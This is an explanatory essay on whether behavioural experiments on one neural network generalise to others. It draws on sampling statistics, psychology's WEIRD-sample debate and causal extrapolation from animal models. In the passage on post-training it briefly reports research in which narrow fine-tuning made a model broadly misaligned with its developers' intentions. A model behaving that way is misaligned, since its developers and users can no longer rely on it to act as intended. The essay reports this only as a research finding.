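# Generalising from behavioural experiments on one neural network to other networks

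## Neural networks, behavioural experiments and the kinds of conclusion drawn from them

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output through very many simple calculations. Programmers choose the form of the calculations, and training on examples sets most of the numbers in them. Because nobody specifies the trained network's behaviour in advance, researchers have to test it to find out what it does. They test one or a few networks and often state their conclusions about a much wider group, such as "language models" (networks trained to predict text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) or "neural networks". Whether this generalisation is sound depends on what the tested and untested networks have in common, and it is hardest to defend when their basic designs differ.

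The step is also hard to avoid, because companies withdraw the networks that researchers test. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a list of the company's models and their retirement dates, shows that the version of Claude Opus 4.1 dated 5 August 2025 was retired exactly a year later, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated 29 September 2025 was retired on 30 November 2026. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and two versions of GPT-4o from 2024 in January 2027. Running, writing up and publishing an experiment can take as long as a network stays in service, and readers then apply the conclusion to a successor that the experimenters never saw. *In cautious defense of LLM-ology* (Trott, 2023) had already discussed the objection that whatever researchers learned about GPT-3 might be obsolete as soon as GPT-4 came out.

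### What makes two networks different

The *architecture* of a network is the design fixed before training, which sets the calculations the network performs and how its parts connect. The *weights* are the numbers in those calculations that training adjusts. The smaller version of BERT, a language model from 2018, has 12 layers of calculations and more than 100 million weights, which was large at the time.

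Three architectures come up often in this field. A *convolutional network*, long the standard design for images, slides small filters across a picture and applies the same weights at every position, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner can detect the same edge anywhere else. Later layers combine these local patterns into larger shapes.

A *Transformer*, the architecture of most language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token, an operation called attention computes how relevant every earlier token is and combines information from them accordingly. The model can therefore use information from anywhere in the preceding text, but longer texts require more computation. BERT is a slightly different Transformer that also attends to later tokens.

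A *state-space model*, such as Mamba, processes tokens in order and updates a fixed-size summary of them at each step. This takes less computation for long texts, but the model cannot recover details that the summary has lost. Some released models mix attention layers with state-space layers, so architectures are not always distinct.

Training starts from mostly random weights and adjusts them little by little to improve a score, the *training objective*, on a set of examples, the *training data*. For most language models the score measures how well the network predicts the next token; for BERT it was mainly how well it filled in hidden words. A *random seed* is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) isolated the seed's effect by comparing ten training runs at each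 of five sizes of small Transformer, keeping the code, settings and body of text the same and changing only the seed.

Commercial assistants go through a further stage, *post-training*, in which developers train a finished text predictor on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. Post-training can change behaviour a great deal without changing the architecture. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), earlier gains in capability came largely from bigger models and more initial training, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

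In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), Trott writes a *model instance*, meaning one particular trained network, as the letter m with three subscripts: A for the architecture, θ for the weights before training and D for the training data. Changing any of the three gives a different instance. The notation has no separate symbol for the objective or for post-training, so one has to include them under the existing subscripts or add new ones. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, use a broader term, "training recipe", for everything about training that a developer can control, including seeds. Models that share central parts of a recipe form a *family*, such as Llama or Qwen.

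### What a behavioural experiment measures

In a behavioural experiment, the researcher controls a network's inputs and measures its outputs without looking inside. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the name for this approach, "machine behaviour", to a 2019 article by Rahwan and colleagues, who proposed studying intelligent machines somewhat as biologists study animals. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to language models, using the methods of experimental psychology. *MacBehaviour* (2024) describes a software package for running such experiments on language models as black boxes.

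Researchers who run behavioural experiments treat a network as a black box, even though every weight of some networks is open to inspection. Trott gives a good reason for this. Anyone with the weights can calculate how the network will respond to one particular sentence, but a list of a hundred million numbers does not provide a rule for how it responds to a whole class of sentences. Researchers use behavioural experiments to look for such rules, and can also run them on commercial models whose weights no outsider can see.

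Suppose a researcher asks an assistant to recommend one of two restaurants, each described in a sentence. She puts each restaurant first in half of its trials. In 700 of 1,000 trials, the assistant recommends the restaurant named first. An assistant unaffected by order would have picked the first-named one about 500 times, give or take 30 or so. Swapping the order is the *control*, which ensures that the quality of the restaurants cannot explain the result. Hagendorff and colleagues regard good controls as a large part of designing experiments well, because an experiment has to rule out other explanations of the behaviour before it counts as evidence for the one that interests the researcher.

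An experimenter needs many trials because most language models choose their words partly by chance. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a research agenda by a large group of mostly social scientists, therefore recommends reporting the whole distribution of answers, the number of trials and the "temperature", a setting that governs how much chance enters. Experimenters cannot always choose the temperature. Anthropic's newer models accept only the default, so nobody can rerun an older low-temperature study on them under the same conditions.

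For a given network m, the size of the order effect is a difference between two probabilities:

effect(m) = P(m recommends A, when A comes first) − P(m recommends A, when A comes second)

In the example, the average effect over the restaurants is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. König and colleagues use a difference of the same form for changes to a training recipe, and they define external validity in terms of the gap between the effects under two recipes. The definition fits changes to a prompt just as well. The researcher knows that effect(m) is about 0.4 and wants to know what she can infer from this about effect(m′), where m′ is a network she has not tested.

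### Targets near and far

The untested network, or class of networks, is the *target* of the conclusion. Trott (2025), in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines reviewing a paper about one small model and asks how much of its finding would hold if somebody retrained the model with a different seed or on different data, or used another model. These cases give a rough order of targets by their distance from the tested network.

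| Target | What it shares with the tested network | What differs | In the restaurant example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same weights, new prompts | The whole network | Wording, topic or layout of the input | Hotels in place of restaurants |
| Another seed | Architecture, objective, body of data | Starting weights, order of the data | The same model, trained again from scratch |
| Other data | Architecture, objective | The text behind the weights | A model of the same design, trained on Chinese instead of English |
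| Another post-training | Architecture, sometimes the weights before post-training | The stage that makes an assistant | A rival assistant built on the same downloadable weights |
| Another architecture | At most data, objective and post-training | The calculations themselves | A state-space model in place of a Transformer |

The middle of this order is debatable. Two assistants built on the same weights share more history than two networks trained from scratch on different text, but post-training acts directly on the behaviour that these experiments measure. In one case that *AI Behavioral Science* cites, Betley and colleagues trained a finished model further on a single narrow task, and its answers to unrelated questions became broadly misaligned, meaning at odds with what its developers intended. Architectural differences also vary in size, since adding layers to a Transformer is a much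 smaller change than switching to Mamba.

Distance in this sense depends on how many ingredients two networks share, which does not guarantee that they behave alike. A result may not even hold for the same network when the prompt changes slightly. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, opens with a study in which GPT models seemed to have human-like moral preferences, such as saving more lives over fewer. When other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. In other studies, trivial layout changes such as an extra space or different punctuation have moved models' accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. An effect that depends on such details has not been established for the tested network, let alone for similar ones.

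Moving from one network to another usually changes several things at once. GPT-4, Claude and Llama differ in their training data, post-training and architectural details, and developers keep much of this information secret. This is why Lin warns that findings on GPT-4 do not automatically carry over to other models. A provider can even change the model without changing the product name.

### Four conclusions from one finding

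Psychologists distinguish *idiographic* research, which describes an individual case, from *nomothetic* research, which looks for general laws. Trott applies this distinction to language models in a paper mainly about internal mechanisms and the five ways they might correspond between networks. Describing a single case is a legitimate aim. For example, someone auditing an assistant with millions of users needs to know about that assistant, and may not care how Mamba behaves. The problem arises when a paper's title makes a general claim but its evidence describes only one network. The restaurant experiment could support any of four conclusions, each requiring more evidence than the one before.

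Some experiments support the conclusion that at least one network can do a particular thing. One clear case is enough, and it hardly matters how the researcher chose the network or whether others behave the same way. Such conclusions can be valuable. For example, psychologists have long debated whether the human ability to reason about what other people know comes partly from exposure to language. Trott and his colleagues tested GPT-3, which had learned from text alone, and found some sensitivity to what others know, though less than people show on the same task. If the test is sound, the result shows that a learner can acquire this degree of sensitivity from text alone.

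To conclude that the network itself favours the first-named option, the researcher has to vary the prompt by asking about hotels, films and job candidates as well as restaurants, giving both polite and curt instructions, changing the labels, and perhaps using other languages. *AI Behavioral Science* recommends publishing a "sensitivity profile", which records how much the result changes across many such versions. She can attribute the preference to the network if the first-named option wins by a similar margin throughout, but if it wins only under her original wording, the finding applies only to that wording.

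The opposite finding, that this network does not do something, is even harder to establish, because a failure may result from how the question was asked. Lin discusses tests of whether GPT-4 could work out what a character in a story knew. The model gave no definite answer when asked directly, but it answered correctly when the experimenters asked which was more likely, that the character knew or did not.

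To conclude that *networks of this kind do this*, a researcher needs to test more networks, since more prompts no longer help. She first needs to define the kind, which might be assistants from one family or all Transformers trained on text. Suppose she tests ten of these Transformers and finds the same preference in every one. If a quarter of all such Transformers lacked the preference, ten picked at random would still all show it about one time in eighteen (0.75 to the tenth power is about 0.056). Nor can anyone pick at random, since, as Trott points out, research and commercial interests determine which models exist.

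She faces a further problem if she wants to say that they do it *because* they are Transformers. The cause could instead be their training text, since perhaps people who write about restaurants tend to name their favourite first, and all ten networks learned from similar web pages. To attribute the behaviour to the architecture, she would need to test Transformers trained on different text, and networks of other architectures trained on the same text.

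No number of tests can establish that *all networks do this*, and one exception refutes it. For the restaurant finding, an exception is easy to construct. A Transformer with every weight set to zero gives every possible next word the same probability, so it has no preference for whatever came first. The researcher can fairly reply that such a network is useless and that she meant networks trained to do something. But her claim is then about a kind of network, defined by its training, and she needs the evidence that such a claim requires. To keep the word "all", she would have to derive the behaviour mathematically from the architecture, for every setting of the weights.

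## How sampling justifies conclusions about people, and where networks differ

Psychologists regularly use sampling to justify drawing conclusions about millions of people from tests on a few hundred. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether adults in Britain prefer whichever of two restaurants they hear about first. She picks 400 of them at random, gives each one choice, and finds that 60% take the first-named restaurant. The standard error, which measures how much a sample figure typically differs from the true one by chance, is about 2.5 percentage points. She can therefore be fairly confident that the figure for all British adults is between 55% and 65%.

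Her confidence depends on three conditions. The population has to be defined, and "adults in Britain" specifies who could have been in the sample. She has to select people at random, so that the adults she tested differ from the rest only by chance. The 400 also have to be independent of one another. If she had tested 100 households of four, and members of a household tended to choose alike, she would have learned less than from 400 unconnected people. When these conditions hold, she can use the spread of answers within the sample to estimate how far her result could be off by chance. She does not need to know why people prefer the first restaurant, which makes sampling attractive for studying anything as poorly understood as a person or a neural network.

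Psychologists use the term *external validity* for the extent to which a result holds outside the study that produced it. The concept comes from a research design tradition that Lin traces to work by Campbell and Stanley in 1963, and it covers more than whether a result holds for other people. The psychologist may also want her result to hold for hotels, for spoken as well as written descriptions, and for next year, but choosing her participants at random does not support those conclusions.

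### Samples that represent few people

In practice, psychologists seldom sample from the population they write about. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) cites an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, which found that 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries with 12% of the world's population. Many were students. A randomly chosen American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a randomly chosen person from outside the West. The paper calls such people WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and argues that they are often unusual compared with other people.

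One example is the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of a sum of money. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Players in industrialised societies, mostly students, typically offer 40% to 50% and often refuse offers below about 30%. Some theorists took this as a sign of an evolved human sense of fairness, and one group built an evolutionary model that reproduced the students' behaviour only when players knew each other's reputations. Researchers then ran this and similar games in 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In some of the smallest, people made low offers and nobody refused them, much as the model had predicted for players who didn't know each other's reputations. The theorists had mistaken a pattern in their sample for a trait of all humans.

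Henrich and colleagues accept that a narrow sample can be enough if a researcher has good evidence that people vary little in the behaviour under study, or that the people tested lie near the middle of the human range. In both cases, she must already know something about other populations. Comparing just two populations helps only a little, since it can show that they differ but not which of them is unusual. The same is true of a study that compares one Transformer with one state-space model.

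Part of the case against narrow samples is still disputed. One of its best-known examples was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. A study from the 1960s found that American students saw a strong illusion and San foragers in southern Africa saw none, a difference attributed to the San not having grown up among right-angled buildings. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this explanation is almost certainly wrong. Other animals see the illusion too, as do people born blind who later gain their sight. The early data were also inconsistent. Around 1900, two forest-dwelling groups in India showed a stronger illusion than English participants.

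A larger test also found less variation than the critics might have expected. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and O'Donnell, 2018) repeated 28 psychological findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the findings replicated. Effect sizes depended more on which effect was being studied than on who took part, and an exploratory comparison found little difference between WEIRD and less WEIRD cultures. However, more than half of the effects were small, and an effect that is close to zero everywhere cannot vary much. Most of the 11 effects that did vary detectably were among the largest. Generalising from students therefore seems safe for some findings and unsafe for others, and psychologists had to test other people to find out which.

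One response is to make authors state how widely they expect a finding to generalise. *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, published in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, proposes that every empirical paper name and justify the target populations of its conclusions. Authors would cover participants, materials, procedures and the historical moment, and would treat claims of generality without direct evidence as not yet supported. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) has published *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section*, in which the first step is to describe the population clearly. The format suits networks well. The researcher who found that an assistant recommends the first-named restaurant in 70% of trials could write that she expects the same for other short English descriptions of businesses, and that she has no evidence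 about any other model.

### A thousand answers from one model

Lin lists it as a typical error to collect 1,000 answers from a single model and analyse them as if they came from 1,000 participants. If each answer comes from a fresh conversation, the answers may well be independent, like repeated rolls of a die. But a thousand rolls of one die measure its bias very precisely without providing any evidence about other dice.

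Lin's companion paper, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), compares the situation to an experiment on reading. One person who reads 40 sentences provides 40 observations but is still one participant. Counting those observations as separate participants is a mistake that statisticians call *pseudoreplication*. To avoid it, a researcher has to decide what her conclusion is about. If it concerns this one model, she can treat separate conversations or prompts as her units, but if it concerns models in general, each model is one unit, however many answers it gives.

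A calculation shows how much this matters. Take the share of trials in which a model recommends the first-named restaurant, which was 0.7 in the example. Suppose that this share differs between models with a standard deviation of 0.20, meaning that a typical model lies about 0.20 from the average of all models. Single answers also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, the maximum for a choice between two options. If the researcher draws M models at random and collects n answers from each, the standard error of her estimate of the average over all models is

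standard error = √(0.20²/M + 0.5²/(M × n))

More answers shrink only the second term, while more models shrink both.

| Models (M) | Answers from each (n) | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.065 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.025 |

With the same 1,000 answers, ten models give an estimate about three times as precise as one model does. Treating a single model's answers as if they came from 1,000 participants would give a standard error of 0.016, less than a tenth of the correct figure. A researcher with only one model could not detect this mistake, because the standard deviation of 0.20 measures differences between models. Even ten models give only a rough estimate of it. If the ten differ with a standard deviation of 0.20, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to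 0.37.

These figures are for the average over all models, but readers often want to know about one untested model. That is harder to predict because the model will itself differ from the average. The typical error is about 0.21 with ten tested models and about 0.28 with one. If the ten average 0.7, the untested model's share could be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 1, so it might prefer the restaurant named second. Testing hundreds of models would hardly narrow this range, because the typical error cannot fall below 0.20, the amount by which models typically differ from the average.

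Researchers who evaluate models have begun to deal with a related problem, which is that some test questions are similar to each other. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as a single unit. For one of its measurements, counting every answer separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows that on two popular tests, standard errors that allow for groups of related questions can be over three times as large as those that ignore them. Miller's method assumes that the questions are drawn at random from an infinite population, so its error bars show how the same model might score on other questions of that sort. They do not cover other models, although a reader who sees a narrow error bar in a paper about "language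 models" could easily think they do.

A researcher also cannot turn one model into many participants by asking it to play a thousand different people. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, warns against treating such answers as random draws from a population, and describes studies in which they clustered more tightly than real people's answers. When many people guess a quantity, for example, their errors partly cancel, so the average is often close to the truth. Simulated crowds failed to reproduce this "wisdom of crowds" effect, and Lin attributes the failure to the lack of independent errors, since one model was playing everybody. Variation between the characters a model plays shows how that model portrays people, but it cannot substitute for variation between networks.

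### Which population?

A researcher can test many models instead of one, but she then has to define the population she is sampling from. A psychologist can define British adults and, in principle, list them. Trott finds no clear principle for choosing a representative sample of language models. The population could be all models that anyone can download today, but small variants of a few popular models would dominate it. It could be the assistants that people actually use, weighted by number of users, but a handful of companies would account for nearly all of it. It could also be every Transformer that somebody might train, most of which will never exist.

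The choice affects the answer. Suppose the order effect is present in all the popular assistants and absent from half of the small downloadable models. Then "95% of models have it" and "half of models have it" could both be true, depending on how models are counted. For the networks that somebody *might* train, a percentage has no meaning until somebody specifies how to sample them. Testing a typical case, which may justify generalising from a narrow human sample, has the same problem, because nobody can identify a typical network without first defining the range of networks.

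A researcher who settles for released models could test all the important ones, because there are few enough, and would then have no sampling error for those models. But her results would describe only existing models, and the next one released would not be a random draw from them.

Most studies also test a small number of models by statistical standards. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested the cultural values of twenty models and discuss what conclusions a panel of this size can support. A common rule of thumb calls for about 50 models when each counts as one unit. With 11 to 20, significance tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. For fewer than five, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends treating the results as a description of only the models tested.

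### Ten models with common ancestors

The table above is based on the assumption that the ten models are independent, like 400 unconnected adults. Released models are more like members of a few households. Developers train on much of the same web text, start from the same downloadable weights, copy one another's methods and sometimes train a new model on an older one's answers. Two models may therefore show the same order effect because both inherited it from a shared source.

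Survey statisticians have a formula for this situation. If every pair among M models has a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho) between their effects, the M models carry as much information about the general average as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

The denominator is the statistician Leslie Kish's "design effect", which Didenko and colleagues apply to language models. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of models is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. The 0.5 is only illustrative, because measured correlations depend on the models and the behaviour.

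Splitting each model's departure from the general average into two parts shows where the 1.8 comes from. A correlation of 0.5 means that half of the variance comes from a component that all ten models inherited, and half from components peculiar to each. Averaging over the ten models largely cancels the peculiar components, but the inherited component remains in full because it is the same in every model. Adding more related models therefore soon stops helping. A hundred would count as 1.98 independent models, and no number could count as more than two.

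This loss matters when the target lies outside the common ancestry. When the target is another descendant, the correlation helps, because the target also has the inherited component. On the figures used so far, ten related models predict the share for another relative with a typical error of about 0.15, and for an unrelated model with a typical error of about 0.25. Ten unrelated models would give an error of about 0.21 in either case. So testing ten existing Llama models is better than testing ten assorted models for predicting the next Llama model, but worse for learning about models in general.

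Even the figure of 0.25 assumes that the unrelated model belongs to the population in which models differ by 0.20. If every model in the sample is a Transformer and the target is a state-space model, nothing in the sample justifies that assumption. The target might differ by more or by less, and we can't tell which from any formula for the standard error.

### Ten out of ten

Researchers often report a simpler result, that every model they tested shows an effect. As the restaurant example showed, ten models picked at random could all have a preference that a quarter of the population lacks. The same calculation gives an upper limit on the share of exceptions. If a share q of the population lacks the effect, ten randomly chosen models will all show it with probability (1 − q)¹⁰. Statisticians conventionally reject a value of q if it would make the observed result less likely than 5%. Setting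 (1 − q)¹⁰ equal to 0.05 gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26, so ten out of ten is compatible, at the 95% level, with as many as 26% of models lacking the effect. Lowering that limit to 5% would require 59 models that all show the effect.

The 26% holds only if she drew the ten at random and independently. If they came from two families whose members always agree about the restaurants, she has only two draws, and the limit rises to 78%. If she picked the ten because they were popular or easy to run, the calculation does not apply, since models that are hard to obtain might all be exceptions. For instance, popular assistants have gone through similar post-training, so an effect of that training could appear in all ten and in no model without it.

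### Common biology

Psychologists have often generalised from poor samples and turned out to be right, as the 15 findings that reappeared in Many Labs 2 suggest. One reason is that they already know a lot about people. Humans are one species, with the same organs and a common evolutionary past. Henrich and colleagues, despite their criticism, expect people everywhere to share basic aspects of thought and motivation, such as sorting plants and animals into categories within categories. This makes it plausible, before anyone tests the farmer, that a student in Illinois and a farmer in Bolivia see edges or remember lists in similar ways. A weaker version of the same reasoning supports research on animals.

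Two Transformers with different weights perform the same kind of calculations, much as two people have the same kind of brain. A Transformer and a state-space model perform different kinds. They may have learned from the same text with the same objective, which is a reason to expect some similarities, but this is more like two species having lived in the same habitat. A psychologist can use what she knows about human biology to make up for a narrow sample, but a researcher who generalises from one architecture to another has much less background knowledge to use.

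### What networks allow that people do not

In other respects, networks are much better subjects. A psychologist who asks a man to choose between two restaurants can't get a fresh answer by asking again in the opposite order, because he remembers the first question. She usually has to give the two orders to different groups and compare the averages, so she learns the average effect but not the effect for any one person. A language model without a memory feature starts every conversation in the same state, so a researcher can ask it both versions as often as she likes and measure effect(m) for a single network m as precisely as she wants. If the weights are public, another laboratory can run an exact copy of the network.

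A researcher with enough computing power can also control a network's training history. She can train the same design twice on different text, or train two designs on the same text, and keep everything else fixed, whereas nobody can raise the same child twice, once in English and once in Chinese. If the order effect appears in one network but not the other, she has evidence about its cause that even a perfect random sample of released models would not have given her.

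Retraining also solves the problem of the undefined population, within limits. The networks that one fixed training recipe would produce with different random seeds form an exactly defined population, and anyone can sample from it at random by picking new seeds. Trott calls the seeds of one architecture, trained on the same data, arguably the simplest possible population of models, and studied nine of them at each of four model sizes. The calculations above apply to such a sample because it is known to be random. If ten out of ten seeds showed the order effect, the researcher could conclude with 95% confidence that at least 74% of the networks from that recipe would show it. She could afford this only for fairly small models, since training a large one can cost many millions of dollars. And because all ten networks would share an architecture, she could not learn from the spread between them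 how much a different architecture would change the result.

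## Arguments from shared causes

A researcher who wants to generalise to an architecture she has not sampled has to argue that whatever caused the behaviour in the tested network is also present in that architecture. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, points out that social scientists use "external validity" both for generalising from a sample to its own population and for extending a result to a population that nobody sampled. Russo suspects that these require different tools.

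Russo was reviewing *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel's book on how biologists and social scientists carry causal findings from one system to another. The most familiar case is the animal model. Biologists can't put electrodes into people's brains just for research, so they record from single neurons in rats and hope that the results apply to humans. A Twitter account called Just Says In Mice, which Trott mentions in *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?*, adds the animal studied to press releases and abstracts that leave it out. Many papers about "language models" would also be clearer if they specified which models their results came from.

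### Assuming sameness by default

The easiest policy is to assume that a causal relationship found in one system also holds in a related one, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Steel calls this *simple induction*. A researcher who finds that Llama favours the first-named restaurant would then expect the same of Mamba.

Trott objects in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that simple induction makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least. Suppose one researcher knows that Mamba compresses earlier text into a fixed-size summary. This gives her a reason to doubt that it treats the first of two restaurants the same way a Transformer does. A colleague who has never read how Mamba works has no such reason. Under simple induction, he may therefore conclude that the two networks behave alike and she may not, only because she knows more about the same networks.

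It is unclear why researchers should start by assuming that two systems are alike when nobody knows whether they are, even if research has to start somewhere. Simple induction also doesn't help someone who already knows of a difference between the systems decide whether it matters. Restricting the induction to close relatives is not enough either, since mice and rats are both rodents but respond very differently to one of the most potent causes of liver cancer.

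A stricter policy would allow extrapolation only when the same causes operate in both systems. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, shows why this is hard to apply. Suppose an experiment in one population shows that X causes Z, which in turn causes Y. To confirm that the target works the same way, a researcher would have to show that X causes Z and Z causes Y there too. She would then know that X causes Y in the target without needing the original experiment. Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*, and critics of animal research had used it to argue that animal experiments are either unjustified or unnecessary. Some philosophers answer that a result from one system is a hypothesis to test in the other. That is sound advice when the target can be tested, but researchers mostly use rats because they can't run the experiment on the target.

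### Rats, mice and people

Steel's solution is to compare only the stages between cause and effect where the two systems are likely to differ in a way that matters. He calls this *comparative process tracing*, and his main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from moulds that grow on crops such as peanuts. It causes liver cancer in rats, but adult mice seem to be immune. *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1* (Eaton, Williams and Coulombe, 2025) reports that doses as high as 150,000 parts per billion caused no tumours in one strain of mice, while 8 parts per billion caused tumours in 70% of rainbow trout. People exposed to aflatoxin get more liver cancer than others do, but many of them also carry hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. A trial that fed aflatoxin to volunteers would settle the matter but would be unethical, so researchers had to work out whether people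 are more like rats or more like mice.

Aflatoxin does little harm until the liver changes it. Some liver enzymes turn it into an epoxide, an unstable molecule that binds to DNA and causes mutations. Other enzymes make the epoxide harmless by attaching it to glutathione, a small molecule. The risk of cancer depends largely on how much epoxide reaches the DNA before that happens.

Mouse liver makes the epoxide nearly twice as fast as rat liver and about five times as fast as human liver, but it is also about 50 times as active as rat liver in detoxifying it. Human liver has almost no such activity. When experimenters gave aflatoxin to both rodents, the amount bound to liver DNA in the mice was 1.2% of the amount in the rats. Depleting the mice's glutathione raised that amount 30-fold. *Comparative metabolism of aflatoxin B1 in mouse, rat and human primary hepatocytes* (Gerdemann, Cramer and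 colleagues, 2023) cites a further experiment in which mice engineered to lack the main detoxifying enzyme had 100 times as much of this DNA damage as ordinary mice. Comparing epoxide production alone would therefore wrongly suggest that mice are in the greatest danger. They are safe largely because of a defence that people lack, so the rat is the better guide to human risk.

Steel also recommends comparing the late stages of a mechanism, especially a bottleneck through which every influence of the cause must pass. If aflatoxin can cause cancer only by damaging DNA, and it damages DNA in human cells as it does in rats, then no earlier difference between the species has stopped the process. Researchers can therefore justify the extrapolation without tracing those earlier steps in people, and so avoid the circle.

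On Russo's account of Steel's theorem, the finding that aflatoxin causes cancer in rats carries over to people if the poison's pathways do not work against each other and at least some people have an unbroken pathway. The result does not establish how often aflatoxin causes cancer in people. Russo adds that different mechanisms can produce the same statistics, so a researcher who has established the effect in the target population may still not know how it comes about there.

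Estimates of an effect's size are much less secure. Steel's sources suggested that aflatoxin damages the DNA of human cells more than that of rat cells, which would make the effect in rats a minimum for people. Trott notes that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells in living rats, so the setting might explain the difference. When Gerdemann and colleagues tested liver cells from all three species in dishes, the rat cells had the most DNA damage, and the researchers detected none in the DNA of the human cells. The human cells had been frozen and thawed, and they processed the aflatoxin slowly. Gerdemann and colleagues found small amounts of the damaged DNA component in the surrounding fluid, so the pathway was working, but nobody could have estimated the size of the human effect from the effect in rats.

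Aflatoxin was also a favourable case because people had already eaten it and some had already developed cancer, so researchers only had to decide whether the one had caused the other. Khosrowi calls this *attributive* extrapolation and contrasts it with *predictive* extrapolation, where nobody has yet tried the intervention in the target. His example of the predictive kind is a plan to hand out free bed nets against malaria. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Where nobody has ever distributed nets, existing statistics can't show what people would do with them. Researchers can observe this stage, which is the one most likely to differ, only after the programme begins.

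### Whether the circle binds for networks

The extrapolator's circle is hardly an obstacle for a released network, because researchers can test the network directly. They aren't allowed to feed aflatoxin to people, but they can download a small state-space model and ask it about restaurants. An afternoon of testing is better evidence than an elaborate argument that the model probably behaves like a Transformer. A researcher whose claim covers thousands of models may still need to extrapolate, but she can check the claim on any of them.

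She can't do this for a model that a company has kept private or withdrawn, or for one that does not exist yet. Conclusions about future models matter most for policy, and they are predictive in Khosrowi's sense. Nobody has run the target, so there is no record of its behaviour.

Steel's method also works less well here than it did for aflatoxin. The restaurant preference might arise in four stages. People write about their favourite first, training builds this pattern into the weights, post-training strengthens or weakens it, and the finished network gives the first name a higher probability. That final probability is the natural bottleneck, but to measure it the researcher has to run the network on the prompt, which is the experiment she hoped to avoid. If she can't run the network, she can know only about the early stages, perhaps from the developer's description of the design or training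 text. Similarity at an early stage is weak evidence, because a later stage can cancel it, as it does in mice. Two networks could learn from the same restaurant reviews and still differ because one developer's post-training penalised the preference.

Researchers may be able to test parts of the process instead. Khosrowi suggests catching mosquitoes in the region that is due to receive the nets and checking that the insecticide kills them, which can be done without handing out any nets. Similarly, if a developer announces a new architecture, outsiders can train a small network of that design and ask it about restaurants. They then have to argue that the small network is a good guide to the large one, which is still an extrapolation, though between more similar networks. Evidence that different designs develop the same internal steps would also help, but researchers would have to gather it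 from networks whose internals they can inspect.

### Adjusting for a known difference

Sometimes researchers know how two populations differ and can correct for it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures how people of each age respond to a treatment. New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the result for New York is an average of the results for each age, weighted by the ages of New Yorkers:

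P*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

In this *transport formula*, y is the outcome, x is the treatment and z is the characteristic that differs, here age. The "do" means that the experimenters imposed the treatment rather than just observing who chose it. P refers to the population in the experiment and P* to the target, and Σ means adding up over all values of z. The response at each age comes from the experiment, and the only data needed from New York is its age distribution, so nobody has to run a trial there.

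Suppose a prompt tends to bring out some bias, which appears in 60% of answers from models that answer at once and in 20% of answers from models that reason first. If half the models in a population reason first, the average is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. If nine in ten do, it is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%. Two surveys could correctly report these different averages even though each type of model behaves the same way in both.

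A researcher who has tested only one model can't use the formula. Suppose her model reasons first and is biased in 20% of its answers. The rate for models that answer at once could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the average for the population where half the models reason first could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. Where nine in ten do, the range narrows to between 18% and 28%, but only if her model is typical of those that reason first, which she could learn only by testing a sample of them. She also has no evidence that reasoning affects the bias, because she has nothing to compare her model with. If she can switch its reasoning off, she can measure both rates in one network, but she still has to assume that other networks have the same two rates.

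A new architecture is a bigger problem. If z is the architecture and the researcher has tested only Transformers, then for state-space models the formula puts all the weight on a response that nobody has measured.

Even with several types of model in the experiment, the answer depends on choosing the right z. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which is correlated with age but doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment. If New Yorkers acquire the skill at a different age, people with equal skill in the two cities will differ in age and so respond differently. A researcher could make the same mistake by sorting models by size. Suppose 80% of the large models in her experiment reason first, so that large models are biased in 28% of their answers. If only 40% of large models in the target reason first, they will be biased in 44% of their answers, but she would carry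 over the 28% and believe she had made the adjustment.

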